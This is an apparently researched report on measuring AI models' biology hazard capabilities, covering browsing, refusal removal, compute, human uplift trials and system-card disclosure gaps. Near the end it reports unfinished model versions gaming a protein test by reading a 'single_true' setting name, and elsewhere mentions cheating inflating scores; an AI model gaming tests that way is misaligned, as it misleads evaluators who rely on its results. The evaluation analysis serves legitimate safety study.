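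Anthropic's Claude Fable models are largely missing from this evidence because they refuse so often. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Claude Fable 5 but encountered refusals. LatchBio, a biology software company, found in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long tasks and nearly all of its biosecurity tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it gave Fable 5. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted refusals as failures and another that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when Fable 5 declines. On biology questions, the first set would be close to zero regardless of Fable 5's ability, and the second would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

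## Scaffolding, training to browse and more computation

A model with a browser may search badly or not at all. Searching well requires it to identify missing information, choose search terms and select reliable pages, and developers train models to do these things. The same browser could raise a model's score much more if the model has had more of this training. Testers can also use more computation on each question, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or several copies of the model.

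In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on hacking challenges with a browser available throughout. Afterwards, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. They don't report these figures for biology, but they do report how biology scores changed as they added browsing and then more training.

### What browsing added to gpt-oss

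Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how capable a well-funded adversary could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which has a model produce answers and rewards the good ones. They first removed the model's refusals, then added browsing, and then trained it on biology questions. The table gives the charted scores for these three versions.

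| Question set | No refusals, no browsing | With browsing | With browsing and biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 67.0% | 75.4% | about 76% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 22.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| HPCT | 48.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| MBCT | 47.9% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| World-Class Biology | 42.0% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

The table omits SecureBio's fourth set, the VCT, because it is uncertain which of the charted scores belongs to which version.

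With browsing, scores rose by five to eight points on tacit knowledge, HPCT and World-Class Biology, by three on ProtocolQA, and by one or less on the other two benchmarks. The biology training then changed no score by more than three points, and two scores fell slightly. As part of that training, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them, which is the skill ProtocolQA tests. The final version still scored only about half the 54% expert baseline on ProtocolQA, and well below o3's 39% in the same study.

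Wallace and colleagues write that browsing "substantially" improved biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. That is a generous description of gains of one to seven points, and their own gains are only a little larger.

Even the eight-point gain on tacit knowledge may not be statistically significant. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives the size of that set as 60 questions. With one attempt per question, a gain would have to reach about 12 points to be significant. Averaging over many attempts could lower that threshold to between three and six points, but Wallace and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made. If the set was the same size in early 2025, o3's seven-point gain from browsing is equally uncertain. Wallace and colleagues used one TroubleshootingBench question from each of the 52 protocols, so a one-point change on that benchmark is meaningless.

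### What else changed

Wallace and colleagues describe training gpt-oss to mix searches with its reasoning, but they don't say whether the version in the middle column had this training or only a browser. Every version had some training in browsing, because the released model had already learned to browse in its original training.

The final version differs from the released model in its refusals, its training data and its skill with the browser. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. Removing the refusals alone raised the score to 62.5%, presumably without teaching the model any biology. The training data included a tacit-knowledge set made with Gryphon Scientific, which had also helped write the test, so gpt-oss may have become used to that style of question.

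The measured effect of browsing also depends on the baseline. On ProtocolQA, the released model scored 26.5% without browsing. Browsing seems to have lowered the score by a point relative to that model, but raised it by three points relative to the version without refusals, which scored four points lower than the released model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss never refused ProtocolQA questions, so removing refusals can't explain the four-point drop. Either the retraining made the model somewhat worse or the drop is noise.

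A better design would test two models, one with the extra training and one without, each with the browser on and off. With invented scores:

| Model | Browser off | Browser on | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| Trained further | 64% | 72% | +8 points |

Here the browser alone adds two points and the training alone adds four, but together they add twelve. The other six points come from the combination, because training made the browser more useful. A tester who only switched on search in the released model would conclude that search adds two points. Wallace and colleagues report no run of their final version with its browser off, which would have taken one more run per test, so nobody can do this subtraction for gpt-oss.

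### A stand-in for an open model with browsing

OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add anything beyond existing open models. The main model for comparison was R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To estimate what R1 could do with a browser, the study used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search agent reportedly built on R1.

Perplexity's agent scored 43% on World-Class Biology, compared with 27% for R1 without browsing. The gap was six or seven points on HPCT and about one on MBCT. Browsing also helped gpt-oss most on World-Class Biology, then on HPCT, and hardly at all on MBCT. This shared order is more informative than the size of the gaps, because Perplexity's agent is a poor substitute for R1 with a browser. Perplexity built its own search system and may have retrained the model. The agent may also have used a different version of R1, since the reports linking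 it to R1 date from January and February 2025, before R1-0528 existed. OpenAI acknowledges that the browsing set-up for R1 "introduced some uncertainty".

Two newer open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for SecureBio's tests. OpenAI ran them on its own question sets, without browsing or extra training.

Wallace and colleagues expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so a rival that beats it probably is more capable, while a rival that loses might have won under equal treatment. Kimi K2 scored about 75% on tacit knowledge without a browser, roughly what gpt-oss scored with one. The study's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available therefore holds up fairly well, but the scores are not a sound basis for ranking the open models.

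### Why voting did not help

Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting, taking the most common answer from several independent runs. More votes did not raise the score on the tacit-knowledge set.

Voting works when a model's wrong answers are spread across several options. Suppose a question has four options and the model picks the right one 40% of the time.

- If its errors are spread evenly, each wrong option gets 20%. In a vote among 100 runs, the right answer wins about 99% of the time.
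- If one tempting wrong option gets 50% and the other two get 5% each, the right answer wins only about 14% of the time, and more votes make this worse.

Voting changes nothing if the model gives the same answer on every run. The flat result suggests that gpt-oss mostly made consistent mistakes on this set, or that voting corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others. Consistent mistakes are likely when a model lacks a fact or has learned a false one. Running the model again doesn't supply the fact, but a search might, which would explain why browsing seemed to help on the same questions.

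This is one result on one small multiple-choice test. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and asked for plots of score against computation for both the biology and the hacking tests. METR says OpenAI supplied them for only one evaluation. On open-ended questions, where picking the most common answer isn't possible, a model can write several answers and choose the best. Outside reviewers recommended doing this on all the tests. OpenAI tried it only on the hacking tests, where it added at most four points, and declined to go further because it expected little more improvement.

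### Larger budgets

Longer reasoning has a better record than voting. Few biology results separate the effects of reasoning effort and tools, but OpenAI's gpt-oss model card does so on two general tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 67% at low effort and 80% at high effort without tools, and adding tools at high effort raised the score by less than a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, higher effort added about ten points and tools about four.

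In 2026, the most useful biology comparisons involve OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend more computation on each answer. GPT-5's version ran computation in parallel, and later versions may well do the same. The card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life scientists, includes GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI ran with roughly ten times the computation. The card's text doesn't compare Pro with ordinary GPT-5.5 directly, but it compares both with Rosalind. Rosalind did at least as well as ordinary GPT-5.5 on everything except virology. Pro beat Rosalind on virology and apparently on the tacit-knowledge set, so it apparently beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on tacit knowledge too, by an amount the text doesn't give. The text doesn't show which version of GPT-5.5 did better on virology, since both beat Rosalind.

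SecureBio gives scores for an older pair of models. On World-Class Biology, which had grown to 96 questions by April 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% ± 3.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% ± 0.8%, excluding the roughly 16% of questions that each model refused. The seven-point gap is a little under twice the combined margin, so if the margins are standard errors, it falls just short of statistical significance, even before accounting for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

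OpenAI found that gpt-oss's scores on most tasks rise by a roughly constant amount each time its reasoning grows by the same factor. If GPT-5.2 Pro also used about ten times the computation and followed that pattern, each doubling added about two points, and gaining another seven points would require another tenfold increase.

Extra computation and tools seem to help with different tasks. On LABBench2's protocol questions, GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 11 points when neither had tools, twice what GPT-5.2 gained from tools. Across the whole benchmark, which has many look-up questions, Pro's advantage without tools was under four points, while GPT-5.2 gained 26 from tools. When a model is tested on troubleshooting in a short run without tools, the short run may therefore lower its score more than the lack of a browser does.

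### Scaffolds and teams of agents

There is much less evidence on elaborate scaffolds. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology both with and without Codex. This isn't surprising, because Codex is a scaffold built for writing software and the questions don't require software.

Sol also has an "ultra mode" that divides work among several subagents. R&D World reported that this mode raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8 to 91.9. That removes more than a quarter of the remaining errors, but a coding result is weak evidence about performance in virology. Comparisons of a single agent with a team on biology hazard benchmarks are hard to find. Most questions in these benchmarks are short, with little work to divide. World-Class Biology might be an exception, because several agents could search different parts of the literature.

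Anyone who runs such a test will have to track refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 routine biology tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. The range reflects differences between models as well as scaffolds, but it is wide enough to hide any gain of a few points from better organisation.

### What a lower bound allows

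In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI still calls its evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities", for much the same reasons as in 2025. The logic is simple. If S(c) is a model's true score in configuration c, then the most it can do is

capability on the test = maximum of S(c) over all configurations

and a tester who has tried only a few configurations can't have exceeded that maximum.

The bound applies to true scores, however, and a measured score can be too high. Leaked answers may have inflated o3's first ProtocolQA result. Cheating can also inflate scores, and METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Reporting only the best of many configurations adds another upward bias, because the top result is partly luck. If four configurations are equally good and each measurement has an independent error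 of two points, the highest score will be about two points too high on average. Evaluators may also choose a generous scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the same family, reached 84.1% on tacit knowledge when OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as a success. That figure is closer to an upper bound for the configuration OpenAI tested.

A valid lower bound above a threshold shows that the model exceeds it, but one below the threshold leaves open whether the model does, which is a problem for a developer that wants to rule out risk. A lower bound also doesn't indicate how much higher the true maximum is, so it would be a mistake to use it as a reason to add ten points to every no-tool score.

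Wallace and colleagues' approach is more informative because trying hard to raise a score shows how far it can move. On ProtocolQA, their training and browsing together raised gpt-oss's score from 26.5% to 28.2%, still 26 points below the expert baseline. Better elicitation seems unlikely to have closed a gap that size in 2025. On the tacit knowledge set, the final version scored about four points below the 80% expert baseline, and adding browsing had coincided with an eight-point gain, so these results would be weak support for a claim that gpt-oss could not reach that baseline.

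OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached its High level in biology, but outsiders can't check how far below that level it was. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. The margin matters more for an open-weight model than for one that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI can retest a hosted model before giving it a new tool or more computation, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Its estimate for gpt-oss therefore also has to cover scaffolds and training methods invented after August 2025.

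## Studies of people who also have the internet

Most people who ask a model for help with biology can also use a search engine, so a model's score without a browser might still be a fair guide to what the person and the model can do together. The best evidence comes from studies in which people use the internet, some of them with a model as well. Some of these studies also provide the expert scores that developers compare with their models' scores.

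### Experts with search, models without

In April 2025, Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. About three dozen experts each took part of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The models answered from a single prompt, presumably without search.

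This comparison favours the experts, which makes o3's lead more convincing. A browser might have raised o3's score or lowered it slightly, but hardly by 20 points, so the finding that o3 outscored virologists on this test doesn't depend on whether o3 could search.

The comparison doesn't show how much search helps experts or o3, because it didn't include experts without the internet or o3 with it. If o3 had lost with a score of 18%, the result would also have been much less informative, because the lack of a browser could have explained the loss. A developer could not have used that result to argue that the model was less capable than an expert.

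The expert score may be low partly because of the rules. Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the test, told Chow that it covers know-how that experienced colleagues pass on and that may not appear in any paper. The experts were not allowed to consult colleagues, the most obvious source of that know-how. In the lab, a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague and could spend more than half an hour on the problem.

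Images don't seem to explain the experts' low score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts averaged 21.1% on the VCT questions that need no image.

OpenAI's expert baseline for open-ended ProtocolQA is harder to interpret.

| | VCT | ProtocolQA, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| People | About three dozen expert virologists | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience |
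| Questions | In each expert's own speciality | Common laboratory protocols |
| Time | 15 to 30 minutes a question | Not stated |
| Internet | Allowed | Not stated |
| AI models | Barred | Not stated |
| Score | 22.1% on average | Median 42%, "consensus" 54% |

If the scientists had no internet access, a model with a browser had an advantage over them, including in the April 2025 result that briefly put o3 above the median. If they did have access, some may have found the original protocols, and their 42% score would then include the same kind of looked-up answers that OpenAI later tried to remove from o3's score.

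Whether a model appears to have passed can also depend on which expert score is used. On the tacit-knowledge set, OpenAI reports 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the experts' consensus. Every model in its July 2025 comparison scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%. The VCT's 22.1% is an average of individual experts' scores, not a consensus.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models help people who know little biology, using eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long coding tasks, each in only one condition.

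Participants in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI features such as Google's AI Overviews. Those in the other condition could also search the web, and they could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could request a report from Gemini Deep Research, which browses the web. They used Deep Research on 37.5% of tasks.

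| Test | Time limit | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| MBCT | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | 60.5% (best) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) | – |
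| ABC-Bench, DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The time limits are per question for the written tests and per task for the coding tests. The o3 score comes from the original VCT results and covers the whole test, while the novices answered 60 of its questions. The table omits the eighth set, World-Class Biology, which had a six-hour limit, because Zhang and colleagues present its scores only in charts.

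Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of accuracy rates. They estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect.

The internet alone barely helped the novices on the VCT. They scored 5.1% with up to an hour and a half of searching, while a blind guess on a question with five statements earns credit 3% of the time. One participant wrote after an HPCT question that the resources online were far too complex to understand. The control group's scores stayed largely flat as they spent more time, while the scores of participants with models rose on most of the tests.

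The claim that novices with models beat experts is weaker. The novices' 27.7% on the VCT comes from at most 120 answers (60 questions, two people each), so its standard error is at least four points. Their lead of five and a half points over the experts could easily be chance. The novices also had three to six times as long per question, and they still scored below the experts on MBCT.

On most of the tests, the novices scored lower than the best model did alone. A participant who pasted each MBCT question into the best model and copied out the answer would have scored about 49%, nearly double the group's score. Part of the problem was that about half of the participants found it difficult to choose between models that disagreed. In one case, Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers to a VCT question, and the participant searched the web to settle it. Users can do this kind of search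 themselves, but they need some knowledge of biology to do it well.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table where people clearly seemed to add something to the best model, but the difference is too small to show that they improved on the models. The participants' score of 27.8% would be five correct answers out of 18, and the best model's 21.1% would be about four. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants found the questions posted online.

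Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design task, is the most informative about search. Every participant received the key paper before starting, and the advantage of having models disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. When they tested models alone on the same task, with web access but without the paper, the models consistently found suitable literature. This suggests that models help novices in large part by finding the right source, but the evidence is far from conclusive. The task had only about 15 participants, all with technical backgrounds, and their instructions accidentally left out a required section.

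### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same question with real laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended four-hour sessions, five days a week. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them to use the equipment.

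Both groups had the internet. The 76 people in the control group could read websites, papers and forums and watch videos, but the organisers blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Hong and colleagues chose in advance to compare how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but this narrowly missed significance. People with models also tended to get through more of the steps in each task, even when they didn't finish.

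The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the comparison depended on nine successful participants. As a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a lower success rate with models, no difference, and more than a doubling.

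The trial used models that are now old. Participants started with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. His group planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

The models' wrong answers mattered more than the original results suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA assembly task. The task begins at the computer, where participants compare sequences and pick the right pieces from a list. In the original analysis, 56 people with models passed this step and 12 of them went on to succeed, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several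 pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a workable method at their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from that group, its success rate was 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

The errors were in work that a search engine can't do. No web page lists which pieces of DNA in a particular freezer fit together, but a short program can compare the sequences. A novice can easily do a model's web searches for it, but usually can't do its coding. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that withholding code execution from a model would distort a test of novice uplift more than withholding a browser. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current model.

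People in the trial who had models searched the web less than the control group, so the models replaced some of their searching. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Users don't need help to find a video of someone handling cells, and a text answer is a poor substitute for it.

### How much can the user's search replace?

The argument against giving models a browser in these tests is about what the score is supposed to predict. As a formula, uplift is a difference in which the person has the internet in both terms:

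uplift = (person + internet + model) − (person + internet)

Suppose a model in a no-tool test can't give a primer's melting temperature, which the supplier lists on its website. The model fails the question, but a user can look the number up in a minute and paste it into the conversation. Giving the model a browser would raise its test score without changing what the user and model can do together.

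In results from 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT without search, while novices with models and the internet scored 27.7%. The no-tool score therefore overstated the novices' performance. The best models' no-tool scores on MBCT and LAB-Bench also overstated how well novices did.

Other users could do better than those novices, though. Someone who trusted the best model and copied its answers would match its no-tool score, and someone who could also spot a missing fact and look it up would exceed it. Developers worried about a determined adversary should probably care more about someone with that skill than about the average participant. People are also getting more practice with models every year.

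The main objection is that a model's search differs from a user's. A novice may not know that a fact is missing, which words would find it, or which of ten papers to believe. The expert assessments of ChatGPT agent in OpenAI's July 2025 system card support this. SecureBio's testers found the agent better than o3 mainly on tasks that draw on several sources, and they thought this ability gave it some qualitatively new capabilities. SecureBio's virologists could also combine background, experimental design and practical help in a single request more effectively than with earlier models.

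The seven outside experts each spent three to five hours testing a version of the agent for OpenAI that didn't refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, and that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. Inexperienced users would still need both. The agent also made errors of detail that the experts thought could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

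These are opinions from a handful of people, and the experts were guessing at how much other users would gain. They also judged the whole agent, so their ratings don't separate the browser's effect from the model's. Faster searching is a weak reason to expect that users could ultimately achieve more, since someone with weeks to spare can search slowly. In another part of the same assessment, specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, found that the model could effectively synthesise published work on biological threats but offered no significant uplift over existing resources in designing new threats.

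The flat scores of the novices who had only the internet are better evidence for the objection. If slow searching were the whole problem, their answers should have improved over an hour and a half, and they mostly didn't. They could open the right pages but couldn't use them. But a model without a browser can help with that too, by explaining a page the user pastes in or suggesting what to search for. The browser matters most when neither the user nor the model knows which source to look for, as on the World-Class Biology questions whose answers are in one obscure publication. Who does the searching should matter much less on VCT questions, because little of the answer is online.

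Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues separated the two kinds of search, because they compared people with models to people without them. Measuring the difference would require a third group that has the internet and a model with its browser switched off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 28% to 35% on a test like the VCT, a study would also need nearly 700 independent answers in each group, about six times the most that Zhang and colleagues could have collected.

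## How developers' system cards report the difference

In early 2025, OpenAI's system cards reported how much browsing changed a model's scores on some biology tests. By mid-2026, they no longer did. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra each report results on four biology question sets without specifying in the text whether the model could search while answering. Readers have to look for these conditions in corrections, footnotes and outside testers' reports.

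### What the cards state

| Document | Biology question sets | Search or code on? | Both conditions reported? | Blocklist | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research and o3 (early 2025) | Virology, ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge; for deep research, also BioLP-bench and WMDP | Stated | Yes, on some sets | Described for deep research | Some versions tested without refusal training |
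| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | The same three, plus TroubleshootingBench and SecureBio's sets | Stated | Yes, in the accompanying study | Described | Trained away in the accompanying study |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (mid-2026) | Virology, ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge, TroubleshootingBench | Not stated | No | Not stated | Counted as successes on tacit knowledge |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The same four | Not stated | No | Not stated | Scores with and without an adjustment |
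| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, four others | Details incomplete | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Early VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, WMDP | Details incomplete | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, Code World Model | Parts of LAB-Bench | Stated | Yes, on SeqQA | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2; later Anthropic and Google DeepMind cards; all xAI cards | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

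"Not checked" means that the comparison doesn't cover an item, and the developer may still have reported it. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from the October 2025 review by Reed and colleagues, who found that none of the three cards they examined fully described how the developer elicited the model's answers.

Anthropic's general science tests of Claude Opus 4 were the parts of LAB-Bench on figures, protocols, cloning and DNA sequences. Its hazard tests were the VCT, a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and a long-form virology test. Reed and colleagues complain that a reader can't tell whether the 33 questions test facts or reasoning. That makes it hard to guess how search would change the score.

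### From browsing to refusals

In its two 2026 cards, OpenAI describes elicitation for the four question sets in one general sentence, saying that it tried a variety of methods "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Astra's 56% on virology could therefore be the score of the model working from memory, the model with a browser, or whichever did better. According to a note under one of the charts, the estimated running costs account for tool calls, which may mean that the models had tools, though the note may just be standard wording.

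The same cards are much more specific elsewhere. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that the model had Python and web search when it predicted how well variants of a viral shell would package. In the cybersecurity section, OpenAI says that one benchmark ran entirely offline, that an outside tester worked without public internet access, and that the model had web access when it attacked a browser and an operating system. OpenAI clearly regards internet access as worth recording, but doesn't record it for the four biology question sets.

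A likely reason for the missing comparison is that browsing no longer affects the decision these sets inform. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it passed three of the four thresholds. Its virology score is 25 points above the threshold, so a few points from browsing would not change that result. Its ProtocolQA score is at least 8.6 points below the threshold, which is more than any browsing gain that OpenAI's 2025 system cards quantify for biology, and passing that test too would leave the model's classification at High. The comparison matters more to outsiders, who use the scores to follow progress or compare companies.

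Refusals now change OpenAI's scores far more than browsing did. OpenAI reports Astra's scores both with refused questions counted as wrong and with them counted as right. The difference is roughly the share of questions refused, which is enough to work out the score with refusals left out:

score with refusals left out = (score counting them as wrong) / (1 − share refused)

| Question set | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
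|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 55.8% | 60% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Counting refused questions as correct raises the scores by 4 to 27 points, compared with 1 to 7 points for browsing in 2025. On tacit knowledge, Astra passes only with this adjustment. OpenAI reasonably calls the adjusted figure a conservative upper bound, since a model would not get every refused question right.

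OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, on October 30, 2026 showed how far off the two published figures were. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as Astra and no extra training, but refuses less. On the tacit-knowledge set, it refused 9.4% of questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. It scored 78.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 85.0% with them counted as right.

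Since the weights are the same, Astra's 63.3% was too low by about 15 points or more as a measure of the model's knowledge, and its 90.0% was probably at least five points too high. Excluding refusals works much better, giving Astra 86% and Rosalind 84%, a difference of about one question on a 60-question test. This is only one small test, but refusal adjustments can rarely be checked against actual answers in this way.

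Mixing scores that are adjusted for refusals with scores that aren't can make a model look less capable than it is. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that GPT-5.4's tacit-knowledge score looks low in a chart because it is the only one not adjusted for refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 65% without the adjustment and 83.8% with it. Most of the large improvement the chart shows between the two generations comes from this difference in method.

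A similar puzzle arises on ProtocolQA, where Astra scored 41.4%, below the 43.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and generally weaker model. The gap is about two questions out of 108, well within chance, and leaving out Astra's refusals raises its score to 43%. A change in browsing can't be ruled out from the cards, and o3's score did fall after OpenAI blocked some websites, but Astra's lower score can be explained without one.

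OpenAI may also have changed how it turns repeated answers into a score. Infobae reports that the Rosalind-6 score on tacit knowledge is based on the most common of 32 answers to each question. Astra's scores of 63.3% and 90.0% fit that method, because they correspond to 38 and 54 questions out of 60. OpenAI's 84.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra doesn't match a whole number of questions, so it is presumably an average over attempts. The cards' descriptions of the test don't mention a change. Using the most common answer made no difference to gpt-oss's score on these questions, so the effect may be small, but people outside OpenAI can't check.

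The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has an entry for "Biorisk knowledge", which appears to be a new name for the old tacit-knowledge set. The virology set's scoring rule has not changed, but OpenAI gives its size as 350 questions in the GPT-5.6 card and 322 in the Astra card, with the same expert scores in both. The figure of 350 may be left over from the older set.

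### Tools in the design tests

OpenAI's reports on its protein and DNA design tests come closest to full disclosure, but even they don't always show how the tools affected the scores. For the viral shell task, the GPT-5.6 card describes a computer with a graphics processor and 1,000 sequences to predict, while the Astra card describes one with an ordinary processor and 1,100 sequences. The two models' scores, correlations of 0.529 and 0.528, are nearly identical. Readers can see from these details that the models may be equally good at the task, or that Astra may be better but had a slower machine.

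In another test, the model must pick the one protein that works from five similar ones designed to attach to the same target. The GPT-5.6 card says that models had a computer and a browser. The Astra card repeats most of that description but mentions neither. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero. Picking at random would be right about 20% of the time, so Astra's score reflects how it approached the task more than its knowledge of proteins. The lack of a browser is unlikely to explain the zero, because the experimental results are unpublished and a model could not have looked them up.

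The same test also leaked information through its tools. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out that only one protein was correct because a setting on the computer had "single_true" in its name. A blocklist would not have prevented this, since the clue was in the test environment. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

### A search setting that changed the order

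An unstated test condition made a comparison between cards misleading for World-Class Biology. The Astra card, released on September 3, reported that the model scored 61.6% in SecureBio's tests. The GPT-5.6 card had reported 59.7% for GPT-5.5 and 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra appeared slightly better than GPT-5.5 and clearly worse than Sol.

OpenAI's system card for Astra didn't mention web search, though it disclosed other test conditions: the company's safety classifiers were off, the score excluded refused questions, and SecureBio had tested a pre-release version rather than the helpful-only one. On October 30, OpenAI lowered the score to 59.2%. Infobae reports that it did so because Astra had been able to search the web and the comparison models had not.

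With the corrected score, Astra is half a point below GPT-5.5 instead of two points above it. Neither gap means much on a test of roughly 100 questions. But for eight weeks, anyone comparing the two cards would have got the order wrong. Nothing in the text would have warned them, and they could not have corrected the score without knowing that search was on and how much it added.

If the new figure comes from a run without search, as the explanation implies, then Astra, a late-2026 model, now has scores both with and without search on a biology hazard benchmark, and the comparison became public only because of a mistake. The difference is 2.4 points, or about two questions. That is surprisingly small for World-Class Biology, where ChatGPT agent had seemed to gain so much from reading the literature in 2025. Astra may already know most of what it could find, or the 2025 result, based on ten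 hand-picked questions, may have been mostly luck.

### What SecureBio measured

SecureBio's results are the best available check on developers' own figures. The table shows these results for three OpenAI models on SecureBio's question sets. The GPT-5.5 scores come from SecureBio's report on its April 2026 tests, and the others come from OpenAI's system cards.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
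|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | 60.0% | not stated |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2% (59.7% in the GPT-5.6 card) | 68.3% | 59.2% (corrected from 61.6%) |

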